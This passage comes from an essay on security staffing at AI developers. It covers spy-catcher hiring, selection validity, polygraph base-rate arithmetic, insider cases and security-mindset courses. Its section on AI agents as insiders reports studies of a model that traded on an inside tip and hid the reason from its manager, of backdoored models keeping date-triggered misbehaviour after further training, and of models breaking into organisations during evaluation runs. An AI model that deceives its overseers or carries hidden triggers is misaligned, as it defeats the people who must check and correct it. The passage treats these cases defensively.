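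The large developers have turned to the intelligence services for security staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security in August 2025, and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles. In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to a single unnamed person quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Engineers who already know the systems can start at once, unlike outside hires, but they are also the most used to the assumptions behind those systems.

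Open recruitment gives adversaries a way into an organisation. Constantin reports that Anthropic told investors people had applied for jobs there under false identities, and that it expected more to do so. An employer therefore has to verify a candidate's identity as well as her skills, though background checks and clearances are a separate task with errors of their own.

### The market in 2026

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) treats published vacancies as clues to the bottlenecks a company expects, since its plans are private. On this reading, explicit counter-intelligence roles at the leading developers suggest that they expect spies. Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks hiring, considers such roles new at these companies, according to *Help wanted*, a Reuters report of 12 November in The Straits Times. *The hottest job in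 AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives the figures Reuters compiled from Revelio's data.

| Counter-intelligence hires | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

The figures cover counter-intelligence, which includes staff who watch foreign hackers from a distance and may never investigate a colleague. They therefore aren't counts of insider-risk posts, although Huxiu presents them as recruitment of people to catch moles. It also isn't entirely clear whether Revelio counted hires or job advertisements. Ma writes of employees hired, while the Reuters report refers to roles being posted, and one advertisement can lead to several hires or none. Without the size of each company's whole workforce, nobody can say how much of the rise is ordinary growth. OpenAI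 has also laid off some insider-risk employees, according to a headline in The Information's *AI Startups Continue to Masquerade as SaaS Businesses*.

Most of the posts pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. Kathy Lavinder, a recruiter, told Reuters that the top corporate security chiefs can earn $1 million to $4 million, depending on their stock awards. OpenAI offers a senior security investigator a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000 and requires at least eight years' experience. Early in 2024 it offered $140,000 to $275,000 for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience. A senior post would require more experience and pay more in any year, so the difference is weak evidence for Huxiu's conclusion that ordinary investigators no longer satisfy the company. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside* also gives the three-year requirement,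 but an undated copy of OpenAI's *Insider Risk Investigator* vacancy lists five years, so the requirement has varied even for the ordinary job.

Reports differ on whether OpenAI's senior investigator must hold a US security clearance. Huxiu states that the role requires one, but according to the Swedish article *AI-jättarna slåss om oväntad kompetens* in Dagens PS, a candidate may instead be willing and eligible to obtain one. The stricter requirement would largely limit applicants to people who have worked for the government or its contractors.

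Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent, told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience. He now runs a risk-management firm, which gives him a reason to think so, but the salaries suggest he is right. In March, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Hiring spy-catchers does little to increase that number. A company could employ 33 of them and still have nobody who would think to test the contractor's network before an evaluation.

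### What predicts good work

AISI publishes its selection steps. Applicants for technical roles send a CV and a short statement, then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test. Two to four interviews follow, one of them with the institute's leaders. Applicants for other roles have the interviews but only sometimes a practical task. Some posts need security vetting.

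AISI's careers page also describes the people who do well there. They take responsibility, aren't daunted by a challenge, drop work that doesn't affect decisions, build links between organisations, support their colleagues and look for a way round obstacles. These are sensible traits to want in a young government body, and individual vacancies may ask for others. But the list doesn't include distrust of assumptions, and someone who always finds a way round obstacles could go ahead before a network check is finished.

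Psychologists have spent about a century studying which selection methods predict how well people will do a job. They usually report a correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance, where 0 means the score predicts nothing and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Researchers can only measure the performance of people who were hired, and most of those people scored well. This narrow range of scores lowers the measured correlation, so researchers adjust it upwards. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that earlier researchers had often adjusted too much. Its estimates are lower than those in Schmidt and Hunter's well-known 1998 review, which were 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for tests of general mental ability.

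| Method | Correlation with job performance | Average performance of the top-scoring tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | +0.74 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | +0.58 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | +0.54 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.19 | +0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | +0.33 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers against a written guide. In a work sample, the candidate does a piece of the job. The last column gives the number of standard deviations by which the top tenth of scorers would outperform the average applicant. It is calculated from the correlations, assuming that scores and performance both follow bell curves. Structuring an interview more than doubles what the interviewer gains from it and takes little more than some preparation.

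Even so, a correlation of 0.42 accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation in performance. A more serious problem for a safety organisation is that these studies mostly measure performance by supervisors' ratings. A supervisor with a deadline may well give a low rating to the engineer who delays a run to test the network, particularly if the network turns out to be sealed. A hiring method that predicts high ratings could then select against the habit the organisation wants. No large body of research shows which methods predict whether somebody will notice a rare, serious flaw.

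*A Meta-Analysis of Personality and Workplace Safety* (Beus, Dhanani and McCord, 2015) pooled studies of how personality relates to unsafe behaviour at work. Agreeable and conscientious workers behaved more safely, while extraverted and neurotic workers behaved less safely. Openness to experience made no difference. Agreeableness explained more of the variation in behaviour than any other broad trait, and thrill-seeking, one facet of extraversion, was a better predictor than extraversion as a whole. But workers' perceptions of how seriously their employer took safety accounted for most of the explained variation.

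The unsafe behaviour in such studies is mostly a worker's own, such as skipping a procedure or leaving off protective equipment, and considerate people do less of it. But a very agreeable person may find it harder to tell six tired colleagues that they can't start the run, so an employer shouldn't conclude that it needs agreeable people. The finding about employers is more useful. If staff behave safely mainly because they believe their managers want them to, careful hiring will achieve little in a company whose managers don't want this.

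### Who is fit to judge

All these methods work only if somebody can tell a good answer from a bad one. Yudkowsky calls this problem Graham's Design Paradox, after Paul Graham's remark about chief executives who lack taste in design. He applies it to AI in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in 2017 and published in 2022. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly the whole range of human mental work. Yudkowsky argues that people with only ordinary paranoia may not recognise the deeper skill in others, while people below that level can't distinguish useful paranoia from a well-dressed executive's empty talk about risk, and that neither group tends to realise what it is missing.

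One of his six dimensions is "alignment mindset", which combines the security mindset with an understanding of how AI systems think. He rates a project at the token level if some of the people in charge vaguely understand that an AI won't automatically do what the boss wants, and have hired people who at least appear to be doing technical work on the problem. At the improving level, the leaders have ordinary paranoia about AI and expect alignment to take some extra effort, and the safety group produces technical work that is neither obvious nor wrong.

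The adequate level is far higher. Someone with the full security mindset, who has already shown she can devise new and deep safety measures, leads the technical work with almost unlimited authority. The project has written down as plain facts the assumptions on which safety depends, and checks that they stay true. Everyone involved expects the task to be extremely hard and dangerous. Yudkowsky says he recognises only two grades, adequate and not adequate, and supplied the others because a researcher asked for them.

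An outsider could ask to see the written assumptions, find out who monitors them, and look for a case in which the technical lead overruled a commercial manager. She couldn't easily check whether the lead's safety measures are deep. On this problem, Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that success "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares". He made a partial exception for the researcher Paul Christiano, who he thought could at least follow someone else's deep analysis. He also thought this dimension was so difficult because there were no instructions that didn't depend on particular people.

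A confident crank would also tell a sponsor that hardly anyone else was fit to judge, so hearing this doesn't help the sponsor tell a crank from an expert. When trusted people disagree, as Yudkowsky and Christiano did about Christiano's plan for AI, the sponsor has no way to decide between them. The adequate level also requires a particular belief in addition to skill, so a researcher who studied the problem with great care and decided that alignment was only moderately hard would fail it.

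Yudkowsky may still be right about the paradox. Patients can't judge surgery either, but they can ask how many of a surgeon's patients survived, and nobody has a comparable record of preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. His argument is weaker for people who find flaws than for people who design systems, because checking a flaw is often much easier than finding one. A manager who could never have discovered the open route can still watch an engineer load a public web page from inside the supposedly sealed network. She can't watch a similar demonstration that a design is secure. The best she can do is let other people attack it for a long time, as cryptographers do with a new cipher.

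The US nuclear navy long relied on Admiral Hyman Rickover's judgement to choose its officers. He ran its reactor programme for more than three decades, until 1982, and personally interviewed applicants after his engineers had questioned them on technical subjects. He was famous for unsettling candidates, and reputedly seated them on a chair with shortened front legs. In *Why Not the Best?* (1975), the future president Jimmy Carter recalls his own interview as a young naval officer. He proudly told Rickover that he had come 59th in a class of 820. Rickover asked whether he had always done his best and, when Carter admitted that he hadn't, asked him why not.

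If Rickover had the skill, interviewing everyone himself avoided Graham's paradox, because nobody who lacked it made the final choice. It also meant that his mistakes in choosing people affected the whole programme. Selection research gives little support to his style of interview, which varied with the candidate and followed no scoring guide. Nobody can tell how much the interviews contributed to the navy's long record without a reactor accident, because the same officers also went through demanding training and frequent inspections, and they ran conservatively designed reactors. The interviews' most reliable effect may have been to show the officers who got through, from the first day, that the man in charge cared about details.

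If an organisation has no one like Rickover and its judges can't tell good candidates from those who only seem good, raising the hiring bar won't help. In signal detection theory, such judges have zero sensitivity, so a stricter criterion rejects the same proportion of both groups. Borrowing judges from outside or using a test whose right answers are already known would help more.

### A test built on the unchecked evaluation

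Accident inquiries can supply those answers. Once investigators have worked out which check was missing, an interviewer can easily tell whether a candidate asks about it. A work sample for an evaluator or security engineer could use the running example with the details changed.

The candidate gets a short folder and 90 minutes. The folder contains a contractor's note saying that the environment has no internet connection, a network diagram, the instructions for the model, a summary of 20 earlier runs with no reported problems, and an email from a manager who needs results by Friday. One server on the diagram also appears, under another name, in a list of office equipment. The candidate must write down whether she would start the run, what she would want to know first, and how long it would take to find out.

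A strong candidate breaks the claim that "the environment is isolated" into facts that someone can check, and notices that nobody in the folder has checked them. She gives little weight to the model's instructions or the 20 quiet runs, and asks about the server. She then proposes a proportionate check, such as an hour's test from inside the network, and says which result would satisfy her, who should see it and what she would tell the manager.

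One kind of weak answer comes from a trusting candidate, who plans the evaluation in detail but never questions the note. Another comes from a candidate who lists 40 ways a model might escape, doesn't rank them, and refuses to start until someone has ruled them all out. The length of that second answer may impress an inexperienced marker, so the scoring guide should give credit for ranking the dangers and for saying at what point the run could go ahead.

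The test also needs folders with no flaw. Suppose each candidate sees eight, four with a real flaw and four in which a named engineer has recently tested the network and attached the results. Someone who holds all eight runs catches every flaw but shows no ability to tell the cases apart. Someone who holds three of the flawed runs and one of the sound ones has a sensitivity, or d′, of about 1.35. Eight folders are too few for d′ to mean much by itself, because a candidate who tossed a coin for each would do at least that well about one time in ten. The markers therefore have to read the candidates' reasons as well as count their decisions, and two markers should score each answer before comparing notes.

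So far this mostly tests ordinary paranoia. To test for the deeper skill, the interviewer could ask the candidate to redesign the environment so that nobody has to take the contractor's word for anything. Many people will add alarms and filters. A better designer works out what the evaluation needs from outside, and removes the connection if it needs nothing. Graham's paradox applies here too, because the marker may not see why one design is better. The organisation can reduce this problem by giving each design to an experienced attacker and scoring it partly by what the attacker breaks.

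AI models can now write a respectable answer to almost any take-home exercise, so the employer should run the test on its own premises. Candidates also talk to each other, so it should retire each test folder after some use. It should keep the scores and compare them with what each recruit later catches, misses and stops unnecessarily. If the true correlation were 0.33, the figure for work samples in general, an employer would need about 70 hires for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. An evaluator that hires five people a year would need 14 years to reach that number alone, so evaluators have good reason to use the same test and pool their results.

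## Vetting staff and watching for insiders

An insider is a person with legitimate access who uses it, willingly or under pressure, to do harm. Insiders may be excellent at their jobs. A folder test can show whether a candidate notices that nobody has checked the network, but not whether she would sell its passwords. Organisations therefore judge trustworthiness separately from skill, before giving somebody access and repeatedly for as long as that person has it.

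Figures on insiders need some care because the word has more than one meaning. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on personnel security and AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) note that the UK's national authority for personnel security changed its definition in 2023. The term used to cover people who exploit their access or intend to, a small minority, but it now covers anyone who has or once had authorised access, including every employee. Martin and Mercer also say that many established practices in personnel security have little evidence behind them.

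### What a clearance establishes

An employer first has to find out whether applicants are who they claim to be. In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors about applicants with false identities, Constantin reports. KnowBe4, an American company that trains other firms' staff in security, had hired such an applicant in 2024. It interviewed him four times by video and ran a background check, but nobody confirmed that he was the person whose record was checked. The check came back clean because the applicant, a North Korean, was using a real American's stolen identity. The company noticed only when his new laptop began loading malicious software.

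Governments vet staff more extensively. AISI hires under the British system, which has three main levels of clearance. The last column shows how many years of recent UK residence each level usually requires, according to AISI's *Careers* page.

| Level | Meant for | Main checks | UK residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Terrorism Check (CTC) | Work close to public figures, or to sites and material useful to terrorists | Identity, past jobs, a questionnaire, criminal records, records of the security service MI5 | 2 years or more |
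| Security Clearance (SC) | Regular, unsupervised access to secret material | The same, plus credit and financial history | 2 years or more |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular, unsupervised access to top secret material | The same, plus a long personal interview, a fuller review of finances, and interviews with people who know the applicant | 10 years or more |

A private developer can't search MI5's files, so even a strict company has less to go on than the lowest row of the table.

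Most of these checks look for lies on the form and for things someone could use to pressure the applicant, such as debts or a secret. Because they cover only the applicant's past, they can't detect problems that arise after hiring. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, largely because he needed money. Anthropic's filing also warns that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join.

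Officials used to repeat the investigation every five or ten years. The US government has largely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records for changes. One reason was the 2013 shooting at the Washington Navy Yard, where Aaron Alexis, a contractor with a secret clearance, killed 12 people. Police had arrested him over a gunshot in 2010, three years into his ten-year clearance. Weeks before the attack, police in Rhode Island told the local naval station that he was hearing voices. An automatic search would probably have found the arrest, but the navy already had the Rhode Island warning and needed someone to act on it.

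### Ten spies among 10,000

Continuous vetting, polygraph tests and software that watches for odd behaviour at work all have to find a few harmful people among many harmless ones. A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, showed how hard it is to find those few people.

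The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, so the base rate (the share of employees who are spies) is 1 in 1,000. It gave the test an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that if an examiner tested one spy and one honest employee picked at random, the spy would have the more suspicious result nine times in ten. That figure is generous for a polygraph used to screen staff. Examiners can still choose how suspicious a result has to be before somebody fails.

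| | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Set to spare the innocent | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the first setting, 8 of the 10 spies fail the test, but so do 1,598 innocent people, so about 1 in 200 of those who fail is a spy. With the second, only 41 people fail, but 39 of them are innocent, and 8 of the 10 spies pass. Both rows describe the same test, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8, and differ only in the criterion for failing.

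The reason is easiest to see in odds:

odds that a person who fails is a spy = odds before the test × H/F

H is the share of spies who fail the test, and F is the share of innocent people who fail it. Before the test, the odds that someone is a spy are 1 to 999. With the first setting, H is 0.8 and F is 0.16, so failing multiplies those odds by five, to about 1 to 200. The test is useful, but spies are so rare that someone who fails is still far more likely to be innocent.

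A test that caught 8 of the 10 spies would have to flag fewer than 8 of the 9,990 innocent employees for most of the people it flagged to be spies. That requires a d′ of about 4, more than twice the committee's generous assumption. No method of predicting betrayal is known to be nearly that accurate.

Testing the 1,606 people again would help less than it would if the results were independent, because somebody who sweats when a stranger questions her loyalty will sweat the second time too. With independent results, the second round would leave about 6 spies and 256 innocent people, and a third would leave 5 and 41. Checking travel records or bank accounts adds more than another test, because honest people who are nervous don't usually have unexplained money.

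The arithmetic applies to any screening tool, including software that employers describe as intelligent. At a company of 5,000 people, a monitoring system that wrongly flagged only one employee in 1,000 each working day would produce five false alarms a day and about 1,250 a year. After that many false alarms, investigators may review new alerts less carefully.

Defenders of the polygraph argue that it also leads some people to confess and may deter others from applying. The committee accepted that this could happen, but these effects depend on people believing in the machine and would be about as strong with one that did nothing. The committee judged the polygraph too inaccurate to justify relying on it to screen federal employees, and worried that managers would be less watchful of anyone who passed, as Ames did twice while working for Moscow.

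An employer should therefore treat an alert as a reason to start an inquiry, never as a reason to dismiss someone. The first step should be simple and private, such as checking whether the employee was working on a project that explains the downloads. It also makes sense to put less effort into predicting who will betray the organisation and more into limiting what any one person can do. Such limits work without anyone having to identify the spies, and they don't put innocent employees under suspicion for seeming nervous. For example, if copying a model's weights requires two people, and a computer picks the second at random from the 10,000 employees, the chance that both are spies is about one in a million. That figure assumes that nobody can choose their partner and that the second person actually checks what the first is doing.

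### Warning signs that nobody put together

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), nuclear security researchers Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected failures of this kind from nuclear sites, armies, casinos and elsewhere. Most of their ten lessons name a mistaken assumption organisations make. The first is that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations. Others are that background checks will solve the problem, that colleagues will read warning signs correctly, that insiders never conspire, that staff follow the security rules, and that only malicious acts matter.

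The last of these covers the team in the unchecked evaluation. Everyone on that team might hold the highest clearance in the table and still start the run with an open route to the internet, because vetting is meant to detect disloyalty, not mistaken assumptions like the one that created the danger.

Warning signs were handled worst in the case of Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The Justice Department concluded that Ivins did it alone. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court heard the evidence. In 2011 another National Research Council committee found that the science alone couldn't prove where the spores came from.

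Whether or not Ivins sent the letters, the laboratory missed many warning signs about him while he had access to anthrax. On an Army medical form in the 1980s, he put question marks beside entries for hallucinations and improbable beliefs, and nobody followed up. In 2000 he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. The counsellor was alarmed, but word never reached the laboratory. That summer he described his paranoid thoughts in emails to a friend who had worked with him, and joked about a tabloid headline on a paranoid man who handled anthrax. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists read his medical records with a court's permission and concluded in a 2011 report that his history would have disqualified him from a clearance if the people responsible had known of it.

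So the form went to the Army, the plan to a counsellor and the emails to a friend, and nobody had the job of putting them together. The counsellor and the friend also had decent reasons to stay quiet. A counsellor owes her patient confidentiality, and a friend who receives an unhappy email doesn't usually think of reporting it.

Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. Thousands of people in sensitive jobs take antidepressants or send gloomy messages, and nearly all of them are harmless, so these signs barely raise the probability that someone is a threat. Describing a plan to poison somebody is much stronger evidence, because hardly any innocent person does it. If an employer treats every visit to a therapist as a warning sign, the main result will be that staff avoid therapists.

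The US armed forces had dealt with part of this problem since the 1960s through their personnel reliability programme for people who work with nuclear weapons. Commanders and medical staff assess each person before certifying them for the work, and continue to monitor them afterwards. Members have to report their own difficulties and each other's, and a commander can take someone off the work for a few weeks to resolve a problem. In the mid-1970s the programme covered more than 100,000 people and removed about 4 per cent of them in a year, most often for drug abuse. Nobody at Fort Detrick was in a comparable programme in 2001. The Army later set one up for people who handle dangerous pathogens.

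A test gives a smaller share of false alarms in a reliability programme than in a search for spies, because unfitness is far more common than treason. If 4 per cent of 10,000 people are unfit and a test is as accurate as the committee's polygraph at its first setting, about 1 in 6 of those it flags will be unfit, compared with 1 in 200 in the search for spies. The mistakes also do less harm. An innocent person moved to other duties for three weeks loses something but keeps her career, as long as colleagues don't treat a temporary removal as a disgrace. If they do, members will hide their problems, and the programme depends heavily on people speaking up.

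### A recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineering lead and Saudi national, on 9 October, and CBS News reported the charge the following week in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* (2026). He had joined OpenAI from Meta in 2025, according to his LinkedIn profile (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and all claims about his conduct are allegations unless a court finds them proved.

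The criminal complaint describes several gaps in OpenAI's precautions. According to an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), the room had no camera when somebody installed the device. Cameras elsewhere had recorded Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, though he wasn't authorised to use it or attend meetings there. He had also allegedly used a workplace software tool repeatedly to ask about buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. After finding the device, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him going in and checking behind the television.

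If that is right, an employee without permission to use the room could still walk into it, so the restriction depended on people obeying it. The footage and the software queries existed before the discovery, but nothing in the complaint suggests anyone had acted on them. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI much for this, because engineers walk past conference rooms and look up calendars all day, and a system that raised an alarm each time would produce more alarms than investigators could handle. A lock on the door would have needed no judgement about anybody's motives. OpenAI did find the device within about two days of its installation, which is quick compared with the nearly nine years Ames spied before his arrest.

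The official description of the case has changed a good deal. In October the attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the alleged attempt a serious threat to national security. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that a judge, Alex Tse, refused bail because he thought Alfozan might flee, after prosecutors cited Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. By November, prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that Tse released him on 24 November on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, and said there was "no spy story" at present.

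The prosecution is continuing. Hindustan Times reports that, at the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them allegedly of meetings at OpenAI, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. Alfozan is charged with intercepting private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence wants a later date.

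AI developers were tightening security at their offices in the same period. Constantin, relaying a Financial Times investigation, writes that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and the FBI, closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and separates private meeting rooms from public ones. Anthropic says it vets staff strictly and monitors for insider risk. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. Meta's superintelligence team has a building that other employees can't enter.

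Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit people. This knowledge is valuable because, as Martin and Mercer argue, the insiders who can do the most harm are those directed by a capable outside group. Former officers also come from agencies where staff accept polygraphs and searches as part of the job, whereas an AI researcher who can move to a competitor next month may not accept them.

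### Who pays for the false alarms

Treating some nationalities as more dangerous than others is the vetting practice most likely to do injustice, which matters for AI developers because they recruit from all over the world. Some states do press their citizens abroad, often through relatives at home, and defenders of the practice argue that ignoring this would be negligent. But nationality is a poor way to find the people who give in to the pressure. Suppose a developer has 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, and that 1,000 of the employees, including 5 of the spies, come from a country whose intelligence service recruits aggressively. Those 1,000 are nine times as likely as their colleagues to be spies, but 995 of them are honest, and an employer that watches only them will miss the other five spies. Nor would watching foreign nationals have caught Ames or Ivins, who were both born in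 America.

Bunn and Sagan describe a case that supports the opposite view. In 1984, after the Indian army had attacked Sikh militants in the Golden Temple, the Sikhs' holiest shrine, security officials took Sikh officers off Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguard. She had them reinstated, and two of them shot her dead. Her officials were right about the danger, but most Sikh policemen had no wish to kill her. A rule that armed guards of any religion could be near her only while other guards watched would also have covered assassins with other motives.

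The fairer approach is to ask everyone whether someone could put pressure on them and offer help to those who answer yes. If a foreign official has visited an employee's parents, she needs to be able to tell her employer without losing her job. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, though its residence requirements still exclude recent arrivals from the posts that need clearance.

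False accusation is the second harm, and the anthrax investigation shows that it can happen even while investigators miss an insider. While Ivins kept his job and even helped the FBI analyse the spores, investigators pursued Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at Fort Detrick. The attorney general publicly called him a person of interest in 2002. In 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million and cleared him. Given the arithmetic, an organisation can't avoid suspecting innocent people, but it can keep the suspicion private, let the person answer it, and have someone other than the original investigator decide what happens. Publicity makes all of this harder, as the first official statements about Alfozan may yet show.

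Monitoring can also destroy the trust it is meant to protect. Colleagues are usually the first to notice that someone is in trouble, and they say less if they expect the security team to punish that person. Martin and Mercer reply that the purpose of personnel security is to build trust within an organisation, by making sure people with access can be trusted with it. This works only if staff believe that is the purpose, and they have less reason to if the same people investigate both leaks to foreign spies and warnings to journalists. OpenAI has dismissed safety researchers whom it accused of leaking. An employer can limit the damage by telling staff what it records, who can see the records and what those people may not use them for.

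Staff will also notice if senior people are exempt from the rules. Executives usually have the widest access and the most authority to waive a check. John Deutch, director of the CIA until 1996, kept classified files on home computers that were connected to the internet, and the agency's inspector general later found that senior officials hadn't pursued the matter properly. A foreign intelligence service would pay more for an hour of a chief executive's access than for a year of a junior engineer's. That matters more than the time saved by skipping queues and questionnaires, which is the usual argument for exempting executives. Meta apparently applies its rules to executives, at least at its restricted building, where Constantin reports that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

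### AI agents with staff access

Organisations now give AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) much of the access that employees have. Martin and Mercer propose treating these agents as possible insiders too. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and observe that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". An outsider might subvert an agent, for example with hidden instructions or corrupted training data, or the agent might do harm in pursuit of its own task. Martin and Mercer think ordinary cyber security can't deal with these threats alone, because it mainly keeps attackers out and the agent already has permission to be inside.

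Martin and Mercer's evidence is thin in places. In one experiment, a language model acting as a share trader received an inside tip, traded on it despite information that the company disapproved, and hid the reason from its manager. In another, researchers trained models to behave badly from a certain date, and further training failed to remove the behaviour. Martin and Mercer say that models can produce such results without intending to deceive as a person would. Their 2025 statement that nobody was actively searching for AI insiders is out of date. Anthropic's 2026 review of its evaluation runs was such a search, and it found models breaking into real organisations.

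Some personnel security practices apply well to AI agents. An organisation can give an agent only the access its task requires, withdraw that access when the task ends, keep a record of what the agent does, and require a person to approve anything irreversible. Background checks are less suitable because an agent has no debts or relatives to look into, and the nearest thing to its past is its training, which its developers can only partly describe.

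Finding one spy among 10,000 employees reveals little about the other 9,999, but 10,000 copies of an AI model have the same weights, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them. Pairing two copies to approve each other's work therefore gives much less protection than pairing two people, and the second approval should come from a person or a different model. However, a developer can test a model with a million invented temptations before giving it any access, which no employer could do with an applicant. The results are informative only if the model behaves the same way when the temptation is real.

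## Training the habit and keeping the people

Limits on access reduce the harm a disloyal employee can do, but they don't help if loyal staff never think to check the network. An organisation that can't hire enough people with the habit of checking has to train its existing staff, and then give them reasons to stay.

### Whether anyone can teach it

In 2008 Tadayoshi Kohno, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, set out to teach undergraduates the security mindset. *Example Security Review #4*, a page on his course's blog, explains that some of the technology he taught would be out of date in ten years, but students could apply a way of thinking to whatever replaced it. He asked them to imagine an advertisement for a fictional product, the Miracle Foo. Most people would think about buying one, but Kohno wanted his students to wonder how somebody could subvert it.

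Students had to post on the blog every week for ten weeks. At least two posts had to explain a recent news event and what might have prevented it, and at least two had to be security reviews of a product or technology. Students who reviewed a product that a classmate had already covered had to add something new, such as another attack or a better defence.

The University of Washington still sets these reviews. Its *CSE 484 / M584 Homework 1*, from 2025, has nine questions, including two about who gains and who might suffer when the product works as intended. In 2008, students reviewed smart pill boxes, among other products. The table gives answers to the 2025 questions for an invented pill box owned by an elderly man.

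| Question | Answer for the pill box |
|---|---|
| Summary and assumptions | The box lights up when a dose is due. If nobody opens the lid within an hour, it texts his daughter. The review assumes that texts go through the maker's server. |
| Who benefits | He remembers his pills, and she needn't phone every morning. |
| Who might suffer in normal use | He may feel watched, and she may visit less. |
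| Assets and goals | His health: he takes the right pills on time. His privacy: only his daughter learns his routine. |
| Threats and adversaries | A visitor steals his painkillers. A burglar reads the records to learn when he is out. |
| Weaknesses | The box detects an open lid, not a swallowed pill. If somebody removes the battery, the texts stop and his daughter assumes that all is well. |
| Defences | A lock, a daily message confirming that the box is working, and early deletion of old records. |
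| Risks | A dead battery is likely and could be serious. A burglar is unlikely to break into a server to study one man's habits. |
| Conclusions | The daily message is cheap and deals with the worst problem. |

The daughter takes silence to mean that all is well, but a broken box is also silent. The team in the unchecked evaluation makes the same mistake when it takes comfort from earlier runs with no visible problem.

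Schneier admired Kohno's course but doubted how much of the security mindset anyone can teach, and thought it far easier to teach someone cryptography or safecracking. Yet in the same essay he claims that anyone can exercise the mindset by trying to see the world as an attacker would. Both could be true if practice makes people look for flaws more often without making them much better at finding them.

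In *Bruce Schneier*, a later interview in Computing Conversations, Schneier described a class whose students had one night to prepare to write out pi to a hundred digits. He thought nobody could memorise that many overnight, so the students had to cheat, and anyone caught would fail. To pass, a student had to work out what the teacher would be watching for. His interviewer, Charles Severance, concluded that teachers can't teach the security mindset directly and that students need open-ended challenges like this one.

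Nobody appears to have published a test of whether Kohno's students find more real flaws after the course than before it, or more than similar students who never took it. Their marks wouldn't show this, because the 2025 homework gives one point per question and doesn't require students to verify that a weakness exists. Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset*, an exercise based on Schneier's essay, gives three points for each of two online posts and encourages students to share even unspectacular ideas.

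That is a sensible way to start beginners, but they don't learn from it which of their suspicions were right. Such a course could lower a student's criterion, so that she raises more alarms, both true and false, without improving her sensitivity. Kohno's question about risks helps a little, because she has to rank her worries to answer it.

Evidence from similar courses has the same gap. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) describes an engineering course whose instructor added a lecture on seeing a computer system as a whole and rewrote the assignment to ask for fuller reasons. Either change could have produced the fuller answers that followed. Švábenský and Cermak (2018), in *Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games*, had students build games of network attack and defence. The students said they had understood the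 subject deeply, and classmates who played the games rated them highly, but people can enjoy a course and learn little from it. A safety organisation that runs such a course could learn more by testing its recruits on a mixture of flawed and sound designs before and after.

### What awareness courses achieve

Awareness training has the more modest aim of teaching all staff, including accountants and receptionists, to recognise common tricks, especially phishing emails, which are designed to get the reader to click a harmful link or give away a password. Researchers have measured its effects much more thoroughly.

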